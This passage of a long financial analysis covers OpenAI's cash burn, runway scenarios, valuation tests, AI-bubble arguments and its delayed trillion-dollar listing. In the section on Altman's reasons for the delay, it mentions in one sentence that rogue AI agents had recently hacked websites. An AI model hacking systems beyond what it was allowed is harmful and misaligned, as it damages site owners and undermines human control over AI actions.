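- If investors paid the full $122 billion, OpenAI would have $80 billion left at the end of 2027 and would run out in December 2028.
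- If Amazon never paid its conditional $35 billion, the money would last until July 2028.
- If no investor paid anything after the roughly $47 billion due around closing, it would last until January 2028.

Even the worst of these cases gave OpenAI nearly two years. The Journal estimated that OpenAI could spend the $122 billion within three years even if it met its revenue targets, according to The Decoder. In August Friar told staff that the March money gave the company flexibility over when to list, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. She was right about that, but all three dates assume that OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn were correct, and those forecasts have a poor record.

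| When OpenAI made the forecast | Cash burn in 2026 | Cash burn in 2027 | Cash burn in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion | $11 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion | $47 billion |
| February 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion | $85 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | not reported |

### What had improved by December

The worry about users has eased most. OpenAI told the Financial Times at the start of December that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, so it passed one billion during 2026, months late. Nearly 100 million people were paying. In early 2026 OpenAI had just over 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, so the number rose by well over half, if OpenAI counted them the same way both times. Paying users made up about 8.5% of weekly users in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI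 Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), compared with roughly 6.5% at the start of the year.

Revenue for 2026 also looks better than it did in April, when OpenAI seemed likely to miss its $30 billion target. It now expects about $35 billion. It took in $22.4 billion in the first nine months and expects about $13 billion in the last three, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). The full-year forecast seems safe, because even if revenue stays at November's annualised rate of $50 billion, the last quarter would bring in about $12.5 billion.

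OpenAI missed several monthly targets but will very likely still beat its annual target by a sixth, so the April headlines could mislead readers.

### Growth stalls again

In early December the Journal reported that OpenAI had again fallen behind its internal targets. Annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below what the company had expected for the quarter. The Journal's sources mainly blamed the lukewarm reception of a new model, GPT-6.2.

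An OpenAI spokesman said that the technology's economic potential was at a very early stage and that "our advertising business is scaling rapidly", according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Annualised advertising revenue has grown from $100 million in the spring to $3 billion. But that is only $250 million a month, and the business reached that rate recently, so it has almost certainly fallen well short of the $2.5 billion that The Next Web said in April it would generate during 2026.

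OpenAI's annualised revenue figure can rise quickly after a few weeks of heavy use for coding, because it adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent product usage. The figure was flat for two months after growing by more than 70% in the previous quarter, and one weak model may explain the pause.

OpenAI has told investors that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. In February it had forecast $62 billion for that year. To reach $105 billion from an annual rate of $50 billion in December, revenue would have to grow by about 11% every month throughout 2027, ending the year at an annual rate of about $175 billion. The company grew faster than 11% a month last summer, but it has never had to keep up that pace for a year from so large a base.

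### Eighty billion dollars of spending

Worry about how OpenAI will pay for computing has grown. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported that the company now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast. Revenue came in above the forecast, so spending must have risen by more, in dollars, than the burn did. Cash spending for the year comes to roughly $80 billion, up from the $55 billion implied in April. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so it would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three.

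CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) gives a forecast burn of $40 billion for 2027. OpenAI now expects to burn $85 billion over 2026 and 2027 together, up from the $82 billion it expected in February. Under this forecast, a saving next year would offset almost all of this year's overspending, but that saving depends on revenue tripling.

Reports of OpenAI's current cash differ. The December Journal story gives more than $130 billion on the balance sheet at the end of September, while Tom's Hardware gives more than $100 billion of cash. If Nvidia paid on schedule, investors had paid about $102 billion of the round by the end of September. Together with the $40 billion OpenAI already had, that makes $142 billion before nine months of cash burn. A balance of $130 billion would mean OpenAI had burned only $12 billion by then and would burn $33 billion in the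 last quarter, which is hard to believe. The larger figure may include the $20 billion due from SoftBank and Nvidia on 1 October.

OpenAI's year-end cash is easier to estimate. The original $40 billion plus the $122 billion round, less a burn of $45 billion, leaves $117 billion, not counting any money from the new round OpenAI was trying to fill.

How long that lasts depends on revenue in 2027 and on how firm the computing contracts are. At the first quarter's gross margin, serving customers costs OpenAI about 61 cents per dollar of revenue. When revenue falls a dollar short of expectations, OpenAI is about 39 cents worse off if it can cancel the computing it would have used, but a full dollar worse off if it still has to pay for it.

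| Revenue in 2027 | Can OpenAI give up unused computing? | Cash burn in 2027 | Cash left at the end of 2027 | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105 billion, as forecast | Not needed | $40 billion | $77 billion | November 2028 |
| $70 billion, double 2026 | Yes | $54 billion | $63 billion | September 2028 |
| $70 billion, double 2026 | No | $75 billion | $42 billion | June 2028 |
| $50 billion, November's rate | Yes | $61 billion | $56 billion | August 2028 |
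| $50 billion, November's rate | No | $95 billion | $22 billion | April 2028 |

Every row uses February's forecast that OpenAI would burn $85 billion in 2028, since no newer figure for that year is public. This makes the lower rows look better than they should, because a company that fell short in 2027 would also start 2028 with less revenue.

The first row matches the Financial Times, which found from OpenAI's July projections that the money raised in March could run out in 2028. So OpenAI has time even if growth is far below expectations. But it would have to act well before the dates in the table, because suppliers and lenders would grow nervous long before the money ran out. In the bottom row, OpenAI would need new money in 2027.

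Even OpenAI's own plan requires much more than the $122 billion. Its July projections for 2026 to 2030 show $840 billion of revenue, $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure, and $262 billion of other spending, which leaves a shortfall of $278 billion. That is less than the $305 billion OpenAI projected in May, but the February forecasts add up to a net burn of only $179 billion over the same five years. Unless the documents define cash burn differently, the projected shortfall grew by about $100 billion between February and July.

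OpenAI had $40 billion at the end of 2025 and $122 billion from the round, so it has to find at least another $116 billion by 2030 to cover that $278 billion. The July projections also came before the news of this year's overspending. Borrowing will be expensive because the major agencies have not given OpenAI a credit rating, as Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Much of the money will probably have to come from selling more shares.

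## The argument that OpenAI is the AI bubble

OpenAI can keep selling shares only while buyers believe in the price. On 29 April 2026, two days after the Journal's story about missed targets, City AM published an unsigned column titled "The AI bubble has a name – and it's OpenAI". City AM accepted that the technology works and that people want it, but objected to OpenAI specifically.

The argument begins with customers moving to rivals. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to generative AI services fell from 86.7% to 64.5% in the year to January 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 5.7% to 21.5%. Anthropic was winning the coding and business customers who pay the most. OpenAI had also signed infrastructure deals that City AM put at more than $1.15 trillion, and Deutsche Bank estimated that it could burn $143 billion between 2024 and 2029. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook warned that without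 faster revenue growth the contracts would become "the most expensive fixed-cost bet in technology history".

City AM wrote that a $1 trillion listing would value OpenAI at nearly 80 times its 2025 revenue, while the oil company Saudi Aramco listed in 2019 at about five times. It argued that investors would pay that much only if growth sped up, so OpenAI had to meet the targets it had used to raise money. The fund manager Ross Gerber said that a company hoping to list at $800 billion "might only be worth $400bn". City AM thought that if revenue never caught up, the most likely outcome was a takeover by Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

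Some of the details are weak. City AM counted Nvidia's $100 billion investment as if it had happened, and Aramco was a mature and very profitable company, so its low multiple of revenue is a poor guide to the value of a fast-growing one. The main point still holds, because OpenAI's price depended on growth, which had fallen short. But if people are leaving ChatGPT for Gemini and Claude, they are still using AI, so their switching is evidence that OpenAI is overpriced and hardly any evidence of an AI bubble.

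### Three claims in one headline

The Irish Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026) defines a bubble as a price above an asset's intrinsic value, meaning a rational estimate of its future returns. On this definition, a crash doesn't prove there was a bubble. Investors may have made an honest but wrong estimate from very little information, or they may have been right about the technology but picked the wrong companies, like the people who bought Yahoo and Lycos when Google was still a startup working out of a garage.

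Irrationality is hard to observe, but an investor can test for a bubble by working out what a company must earn to justify its price, then asking whether the evidence at the time made those earnings a reasonable bet. If it didn't, the buyers were relying on someone else to pay even more later. Investors can apply this test without waiting for a crash. That is useful because bubbles tend to last much longer than people expect, as William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, says in The Indian Express' *Why Silicon Valley says an AI bubble could be good for innovation*.

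City AM's headline runs together three claims:

- OpenAI's shares cost more than its likely profits justify.
- Shares in AI companies as a group cost more than their likely profits justify.
- OpenAI's failure would bring the other companies down.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Larkspur, the bicycle-lamp firm, could be a bad buy at $50 million even if every cyclist wanted a lamp. Its collapse could also ruin its glass supplier, even if $50 million had been a fair price.

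### What $852 billion requires by 2030

OpenAI has never made a profit, so people usually divide its price by its revenue. The answer depends heavily on which revenue they choose.

| Revenue | Amount | $852 billion divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | 65.2 |
| March 2026, annualised | $24 billion | 35.5 |
| 2026, expected | $35 billion | 24.3 |
| November 2026, annualised | $50 billion | 17.0 |
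| 2027, OpenAI's forecast | $105 billion | 8.1 |
| 2030, OpenAI's February projection | $280 billion | 3.0 |

The last row looks cheap, but an investor who bought in March has to wait nearly five years for that revenue and will want a return for waiting. Suppose the investor wants 15% a year, a reasonable demand for hard-to-sell shares in a company that loses money. From the closing date to the end of 2030 is 4.753 years, so OpenAI must by then be worth:

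$852 billion × 1.15^4.753 ≈ $1.66 trillion

OpenAI projected in February that its 2030 revenue would exceed $280 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The required value is about six times that.

This assumes that OpenAI issues no more shares, which is unrealistic. It has to find at least another $116 billion by 2030. If it sells shares for all of that at an average pre-money valuation of $1 trillion, the new buyers will own about 10% of the company. Stock awards to staff, worth up to about $7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, dilute shareholders by about another 1% a year. Together, the share sales and stock awards would dilute the March investors by about 15%. The company would then have to be worth $1.95 trillion, or seven times its projected revenue, for them to earn a 15% annual return.

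Whether seven times revenue is a lot for a company in 2030 depends on how much of the revenue becomes profit. Shares in the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, cost about 17 times their expected earnings, according to the economist Nouriel Roubini in *Η έκρηξη της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης δεν είναι φούσκα* (2026), a December column that ran in Greek. To be worth seven times revenue at 17 times earnings, OpenAI would have to keep 41% of its revenue as profit after tax. Its gross margin in the first quarter of 2026, before research costs and tax, was only 39%.

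In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (NYU Stern, 2026), Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor who specialises in valuing companies, assumes a 20% margin for the AI industry as a whole. If OpenAI earned that margin and were valued at an ordinary 17 times earnings, it would be worth only 3.4 times its revenue.

Revenue could also fall short. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, describes how revenue growth would slow if AI companies matured in the usual way. Revenue would go from tripling each year to doubling, then to growing 50% and later 20–30%. If OpenAI's revenue doubles in 2027, grows 50% in 2028 and then grows 25% a year, it will reach $164 billion in 2030.

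The table changes these assumptions in turn. The last column is the yearly return to someone who bought in March 2026.

| Case | Revenue in 2030 | Value ÷ revenue | Dilution | OpenAI's value | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $280 billion | 7 | 15% | $1.96 trillion | 15% |
| Growth slows in the usual way | $164 billion | 7 | 15% | $1.15 trillion | 3% |
| Revenue beats the projection by half | $420 billion | 7 | 15% | $2.94 trillion | 25% |
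| Ordinary margin and price | $280 billion | 3.4 | 15% | $0.95 trillion | −1% |
| Investors pay a high multiple | $280 billion | 10 | 15% | $2.80 trillion | 24% |
| No dilution | $280 billion | 7 | 0% | $1.96 trillion | 19% |
| Double the dilution | $280 billion | 7 | 30% | $1.96 trillion | 11% |
| Slower growth, ordinary margin and price | $164 billion | 3.4 | 15% | $0.56 trillion | −12% |

Dilution matters least, since even twice as much would leave a respectable return. But a company in trouble would have to sell more shares at lower prices, so heavy dilution would probably come with weak revenue.

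Halving either revenue or the multiple halves OpenAI's value. The multiple is less certain because it depends on profit margins that OpenAI has never come close to earning. The March investors could lose money even if OpenAI hits its revenue projection exactly. Critics and defenders both spent that week in April arguing about revenue rather than the multiple.

### Growth since April

Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg that the Journal's story was true but "an example of over-analyzing" (*OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*, 2026). The story did not make clear whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary projections or more ambitious targets. Munster thought revenue was probably doubling each year, and that OpenAI was on track to be worth several trillion dollars "someday".

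Deepwater owns OpenAI shares, so Munster had a financial reason to be optimistic. He was still right about revenue, which will be about 2.7 times last year's. But an investor's return depends on when "someday" is. Someone who bought in March would earn nearly 20% a year before dilution if OpenAI reaches $2 trillion at the end of 2030, but only 9% if it takes until the end of 2035.

Gerber's $400 billion figure was about 17 times OpenAI's revenue run rate in March, and by the end of November $852 billion was also 17 times the run rate. Anyone who thought $400 billion was fair in April because of OpenAI's revenue should find $852 billion much easier to accept now. Someone who arrived at $400 billion because of the losses has less reason to change their mind.

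These multiples depend on the run rate. Reports in September put it at $70 billion, $20 billion more than OpenAI's own figure, and there are two explanations for the higher number. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that a person familiar with the matter told CNBC it counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that investors had heard of 70% growth and applied it to August's $40 billion, which gives $68 billion.

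OpenAI's revenue isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. When customers buy the companies' models through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its own cut as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price, as You and Bye note. Anthropic's revenue therefore looks larger, and its shares look cheaper per dollar of revenue, than they would under OpenAI's method.

### Damodaran's break-even test

Damodaran starts from a price and works out the revenue that would justify it. He took the $2 trillion valuation then rumoured for Anthropic's listing and assumed that investors need a 10% annual return and that Anthropic will keep 30% of its revenue as after-tax profit. If the AI market takes ten years to mature, Anthropic would need annual revenue of nearly $1.2 trillion by then. If it takes 15 years, Anthropic would need close to $2 trillion a year, because investors would have waited longer for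 their return.

The same calculation can be applied to OpenAI. At 10% a year, $2 trillion grows to about $5.2 trillion in ten years, which is 14.4 times the $360 billion of profit in Damodaran's example. OpenAI's $852 billion grows to $2.2 trillion, so at 14.4 times profit it would need to earn about $153 billion a year. That would require about $510 billion of revenue at a 30% margin, or about $770 billion at a 20% margin.

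For comparison, Google's parent Alphabet had revenue of $109.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to City AM's *ai bubble* news page, or about $440 billion a year. OpenAI would have to exceed that annual revenue within ten years while earning premium margins. This requires growth of about 31% a year from its 2026 revenue, which is far slower than its current growth but must continue for a decade.

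The 30% margin is generous for OpenAI. Damodaran expects the market to split into expensive models for difficult work and cheap ones for everyone else, with margins of about 10% on the cheap ones, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Most of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay nothing. OpenAI also sells to businesses and programmers, so it will end up between the two, but probably nearer the cheap end than Anthropic will.

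Damodaran's full valuation is of Anthropic, and it shows how uncertain the value of these companies is. His central estimate was $1.475 trillion. With revenue of only $200 billion in 2036, thin margins and expensive computing, the value was minus $373 billion and the company would not survive. With $1.5 trillion of revenue, 40% margins and cheaper computing, it was $4.04 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*. He later lowered his central estimate to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, against a listing price of $83. He said in a podcast, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*, that being so close to "a banker's price" terrified him. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at $150 billion, about a ninth of his lowered estimate.

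Two independent valuations that differ ninefold can't show whether OpenAI is 20% too expensive, but they can rule out extremes. To justify its $852 billion valuation, OpenAI needs a result that few companies have ever achieved, and the price leaves little room for failure. But by Damodaran's method, it needs less than half the revenue that Anthropic would have needed to justify the rumoured $2 trillion valuation, so it is odd to single out OpenAI as the bubble.

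### Are AI companies overpriced as a group?

Damodaran also applied his test to the whole industry. He put the combined price of AI product and service companies at $5 trillion, which he called conservative. To justify that price at a 20% margin, they would need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years. The market today is about $250 billion by a generous estimate, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Says AI Has Reached Its ‘Bar Mitzvah*, so it would have to grow twentyfold, or 35% a year.

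In July, the economist Jared Bernstein and a colleague, writing as econjared, argued in *Updating our AI Bubble Call* that the group was probably in a bubble. They pointed to a widening gap between the companies' spending and valuations on one side and their profits and investors' returns on the other. They did not claim to know when the bubble would burst.

Roubini takes the opposite view. At the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000, the S&P 500 traded at more than 24 times expected earnings, and Cisco, which made internet equipment, traded at more than 100 times. Nvidia, its nearest equivalent today, trades at about 11 times. Hundreds of dot-com firms had no real revenue, but very profitable companies are paying for much of the AI boom. He also argues that earlier bubbles ended when builders added more canals, railways or optical fibre than anyone needed, whereas demand for computing is now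 growing faster than supply.

The comparison with Cisco is weaker than it looks. Eleven times earnings is cheap only if the earnings last, and Nvidia's come from companies that are building data centres partly for OpenAI and Anthropic. The economist Torsten Slok says AI profits are "currently being funded by investors rather than earned from customers" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense*). If he is right, the bubble is in Nvidia's profits, and the ratio of price to profits will seem normal until the spending stops.

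Slok's point is partly true of OpenAI, whose customers pay for less than half of its total costs. It is much less true of Anthropic. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, or 4 cents for each dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost about $1.74 per dollar in the same six months. Computing fell from more than 250% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue to 48%. So at least one large AI lab has come close to covering its costs from customers, which nobody could have said a year earlier. (Its commitments for future computing run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and those costs are still to come.)

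In an autumn sell-off, the S&P 500 had fallen 12% from its October peak by late November and the technology-heavy Nasdaq had fallen 18%, according to econjared's *AI Bubble Update*. Semiconductor shares fell 43% after doubling, and CoreWeave lost all its gains since its 2025 listing, while Amazon, Meta and Alphabet came through intact. James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal suggested that a "mini-bubble" in chips and data centres may already have burst. Bernstein thinks there is a good chance that the losses will spread. Both views apply better to companies that supply the boom than to OpenAI, whose shares were not publicly traded.

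### Would OpenAI's failure bring the others down?

Ed Zitron, who published OpenAI's audited figures, makes this argument in the most detail. In *The OpenAI Bubble*, written in July, he argues that OpenAI would be the Lehman Brothers of AI, referring to the investment bank whose bankruptcy spread panic in 2008.

He expects the damage to spread in steps. First, OpenAI runs short of money and stops paying for computers. Oracle, CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras, all of them in debt, can't find another customer of that size. Lenders then stop financing data centres, and investors stop backing AI start-ups because a smaller company has little chance of persuading them it will make money if the best-funded one couldn't. Nvidia's sales growth falters, and investors lose the confidence that supported share prices across the industry.

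Zitron counts $748 billion of OpenAI's contracts in the order books of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and at least $70 billion at smaller providers. He estimates that OpenAI will spend $50 billion or more on computing in 2026, over half of what the world spends on AI computing. His claim that OpenAI intends to burn over $852 billion by the end of 2030 is misleading, because that figure is close to its planned spending on computing. The projected burn after revenue is $278 billion.

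The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus also thinks OpenAI is the most likely to fail first, because it burns the most money and doesn't have Google's wealth. In Marcus's *Breaking news, and how the end might begin*, the investor Steve Eisman, who bet against US mortgages before 2008, recalls that the mortgage business stopped when investors stopped buying the loans. OpenAI similarly depends on investors, because it must keep selling shares to pay for computers.

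Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee had answered much of this in April in *An OpenAI Bubble Is Not an AI Market Bubble* (2026). He thought the market had overreacted to one report about one company. ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot users in the United States had fallen from 55.4% to 38.3% in a year, but the users had mostly gone to Gemini and Claude. Consumers "just have more choice", he wrote, according to Shopifreaks' *Bloomberg Opinion’s Dave Lee says an OpenAI bubble is not an AI* (2026).

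The revenue figures support Lee's argument. According to You and Bye, OpenAI's revenue run rate in August was a little over $40 billion, in a generative AI market approaching $200 billion. Zitron's claim that the industry wouldn't exist without OpenAI fairly describes how the boom started, but it describes the market poorly, since OpenAI has about a fifth of the revenue.

The two writers are imagining different failures. If OpenAI loses its customers to Anthropic and Google, those companies will need more computing. A shortage of it was already holding back Anthropic's growth in the third quarter, so the companies that rent computing to OpenAI could probably find new customers, perhaps at lower prices. If OpenAI instead fails because customers won't pay what AI costs to run, Anthropic and Google would face the same customers, nobody would want the spare computers, and events could go much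 as Zitron predicts. In that case, though, weak demand would have caused the companies' failures, and OpenAI would only have been the first to fail.

Share prices suggest that investors treat bad news about OpenAI as bad news for its suppliers, and most of all for those that borrowed to serve it. In April CoreWeave fell about 7% and Nvidia 3–4%, while the Nasdaq lost little more than 1%. Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave fell again in October, after the correction to OpenAI's run rate. But AI shares fell much further in November for other reasons. Roubini lists the temporary removal of Nvidia's chief executive, worries about Anthropic after its listing, US election results that threatened data centre construction, and rising interest rates.

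Dan Ives of Wedbush called April's fall in Oracle and other shares an "overreaction" and told Estrada that he would buy them. The demand he was confident about held up better than the suppliers' finances. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July, and CoreWeave's later slide shows that a company with plenty of customers can still be a bad investment if it has borrowed too much.

Who would suffer if OpenAI stopped paying depends largely on who has borrowed. The smaller cloud companies have borrowed to build data centres against cash they expect from customers later (Harvard Gazette, 2025). But Viram Shah, whose firm Vested Finance sells indirect stakes in OpenAI, argues in Mint's *If OpenAI becomes ‘Lehman Brothers of AI bubble’* that the biggest companies can pay for their investment of around $700 billion in 2026 from their own cash. OpenAI's $50 billion computing bill is small by comparison,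 although its contracts for later years add up to more than a full year of that investment.

Shah's point has weakened. Zitron wrote in July that the large cloud companies could no longer fund their data centres from cash flow alone, and Roubini agrees that more companies are borrowing. Microsoft and Amazon could still absorb the loss of OpenAI, though it would badly hurt their profits, but Oracle and CoreWeave might not be able to. A takeover of OpenAI, which both City AM and Zitron think likely if it fails, might not save them either. Microsoft could buy the company without guaranteeing its contracts, and would have its own data centres to fill before Oracle's.

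## The plan to go public at a trillion dollars

A stock market listing is OpenAI's most obvious way to raise the money it still needs without a takeover. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, said public markets are "much bigger than the private markets" in an April interview quoted in Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). OpenAI has been preparing to list since at least October 2025, but the expected date keeps changing. The $1 trillion valuation comes from unnamed sources, and OpenAI has not announced it.

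### How the date moved

| When | Expected listing | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2027, perhaps late 2026 | Unnamed people |
| January 2026 | Last quarter of 2026 | Unnamed people |
| May 2026 | As early as September 2026 | Unnamed people |
| 8 June 2026 | No date | OpenAI, in a public statement |
| 25 June 2026 | Probably 2027 | Unnamed people |
| August 2026 | 2027 or sooner | Friar, to staff, according to two unnamed people |
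| 11 September 2026 | Not 2026 | Sam Altman, in an interview |
| 4 November 2026 | 2027 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at a conference |
| 1 December 2026 | First half of 2027 | Unnamed people |

The trillion-dollar figure appeared the day after OpenAI's restructuring. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) cites three people who said a listing could value the company at up to $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "could not possibly have set a date". Altman had called a listing "the most likely path for us" on a livestream that week. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* (2025) reports that he then said on a podcast that there was no date and no board decision. In December he said he was "0%" excited about running a public company, according to Fortune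 (2025).

By January the Wall Street Journal was reporting that OpenAI aimed to go public in the fourth quarter of 2026. OpenAI had begun informal talks with banks and hired a chief accounting officer and an investor relations executive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*. The hires are firmer evidence of a plan to go public than the target date, because a company needs such people whenever it lists.

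Three news organisations reported the September date in May, but they described it slightly differently. Wang and Shetti of Reuters wrote that OpenAI was aiming to list as early as September. The Journal reported that Altman hoped to be ready by then, according to Quartz (2026). The New York Times' *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public* said a September listing was possible if OpenAI filed soon. OpenAI told reporters only that it regularly considers "a range of strategic options".

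Friar was firmer in an August message to staff. She said OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if growth stayed fast, and called the listing "a milestone, another fundraise", according to Dina. Three weeks later, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing. Kitson reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) that Brockman said in November he believed the company would be ready in 2027, and answered yes when an interviewer asked whether it could list that year.

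The narrower target of going public in the first half of 2027 comes from a Financial Times story cited in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). No OpenAI executive has publicly committed to that timing.

### The confidential filing

On 8 June, OpenAI published a short statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). The company said it had recently submitted the draft and was announcing this because it expected the news to leak. It had not decided when to go public and said "it may be a while", since there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company".

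OpenAI made the statement under Rule 135, an SEC rule that lets a company announce a planned share offering as long as it discloses very little. The statement gives no price, number of shares or date, so no official document supports the trillion-dollar target.

By early December, OpenAI had submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC but had not published any of it. The S-1 must be public at least 15 days before the road show begins, so a listing on 30 June 2027 after a two-week road show would require OpenAI to publish it by about the start of June.

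The delay also changes what the prospectus will contain. A company that lists after mid-February generally has to include audited accounts for the year just ended. A second PitchBook note, *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion* (Rolfes, July 2026), listed this among OpenAI's reasons to wait. A listing in autumn 2026 would have put OpenAI's 2025 losses next to Anthropic's first operating profit, which was a forecast and excluded stock awards.

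The 2026 accounts will help OpenAI less than that suggests. Revenue will be about 2.7 times as high as in 2025, but in the first nine months of 2026 OpenAI lost about $1.57 for each dollar of revenue, only slightly less than the $1.60 it lost in 2025.

### Is a trillion 17% more or 37% more?

A listing at $1 trillion would value OpenAI at $148 billion, or 17.4%, more than its $852 billion post-money valuation in March. Several reports of the plan compared the $1 trillion with the pre-money valuation of $730 billion. That difference is $270 billion, or 37%, but it includes the $122 billion raised in the round.

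Based on the 1,238.9 million shares that the round implies, a $1 trillion valuation is about $807 a share, compared with the $687.69 that the March investors paid.

The March investors might gain even less than 17%, since nobody has said whether the trillion-dollar valuation includes the money OpenAI would raise in the listing. If it does, and OpenAI raises $60 billion, the existing shares would be worth $940 billion, or about $759 each. That would be a gain of 10%.

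### List sooner for less, or wait

On 25 June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing. According to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, three people involved in the discussions said that advisers had given Altman a choice between listing sooner at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 to try for the full trillion. Altman called any cut to the target a "nonstarter". The advisers pointed to volatile technology shares and to SpaceX, whose share price had dropped sharply after its listing that month. They doubted that small investors would be very enthusiastic.

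Rolfes argues that by waiting, OpenAI's managers showed that they didn't think they could sell shares at a $1 trillion valuation, because a company that thinks it can do so goes ahead. This is persuasive if the report is accurate. He also infers that investors would have paid no more than March's $852 billion valuation, which doesn't follow. An offering at $900 billion would have missed Altman's target but still given the March investors a profit.

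If shareholders want a return of 15% a year, as in the valuation above, a trillion dollars at the end of June 2027 is worth about the same to them as $900 billion in late September 2026. Waiting made sense for them only if a September listing would have valued OpenAI at less than $900 billion, and only if the company does reach a trillion dollars by the following June.

The valuation matters little to OpenAI's fundraising. To raise $60 billion, it must sell 6% of the company at a valuation of $1 trillion, or 6.7% at $900 billion, with both valuations including the new money. At the lower valuation, existing owners would give up another 0.7% of the company, worth about $6 billion, and OpenAI would have the cash nine months earlier. Insisting on $1 trillion is easier to understand as a way to reassure staff and earlier investors, or to keep a good starting point for later share sales.

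OpenAI could afford to wait. In his note, Rolfes says it had raised plenty in March and was planning a tender, an organised sale in which staff can sell shares without a listing. But he sounded much more worried in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, published the same month, where he said OpenAI was "under capital pressure today" and needed the public markets. The cash figures favour the note, although he assumed that OpenAI would burn about $27 billion in 2026, and OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion.

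Waiting also let Anthropic list first, in November. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on listings, told Morningstar that the first company gets to define "the playing field", including which measures of success investors look at. She added that the second can learn from the first one's mistakes. In January, OpenAI's executives had reportedly worried about coming second. By August, Friar was telling staff that "we are running our own race".

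### Altman's reason

Altman has given a different explanation in public. He told Fortune on 11 September that it was an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). Rogue AI agents had recently hacked websites, and a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Altman said he was happy to delay the listing to do what safety required.

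In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than "concerns of the present".

The dates support some of that doubt. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, eleven weeks before the interview, and the reported reason was the price. Safety can't explain that first decision, but it may well explain why Altman ruled out 2026 after Friar had left it open in August. OpenAI would also have had trouble writing a prospectus then, while its chief executive was publicly discussing pauses in its most advanced work, because investors would want to know how long a pause might last and what it would cost.

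### SpaceX after its listing

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had bought his AI company xAI and presented itself to investors partly as an AI business. It sold shares at $135 on 11 June and raised about $86 billion, according to finanzen.at's *If You'd Invested $10,000 in SpaceX at Its IPO* (2026). The shares closed at $160.95 on the first day of trading and reached $225.64 a few days later. By 23 June they had dropped as low as $147.11, 35% below the peak.

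When the New York Times reported the advisers' warning two days later, SpaceX shares were trading at about $153, still 13% above the offer price. Investors who had bought in the IPO were therefore in profit, while those who bought during the excitement of the first week had lost money. For OpenAI, this was a warning that enthusiasm can fade quickly, but only weak evidence that a huge company can't sell its shares at a high price.

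SpaceX's shares did worse in later months. They first closed below their $135 offer price on 16 July and stayed below it for just over three weeks, according to finanzen.at's *SpaceX Stock Is Trading Below Its $135 IPO Price* (2026). Their lowest price was $104.83, 22% below the offer. On 4 December they were at $131.55 in late New York trading, according to *SpaceX Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis* (2026).

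The advisers' caution looks reasonable in hindsight, though SpaceX is only a rough guide, and OpenAI could do better or worse. SpaceX has rockets and satellites as well as AI, and it earned $4.4 billion in the third quarter, while OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion. A fall below the offer price is also weak evidence of how a stock will do later. Alibaba, Uber, Arm, Rivian and Facebook all fell below theirs, but most recovered quickly, and their share prices over the next year depended on how their businesses did.

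### What the March investors would get

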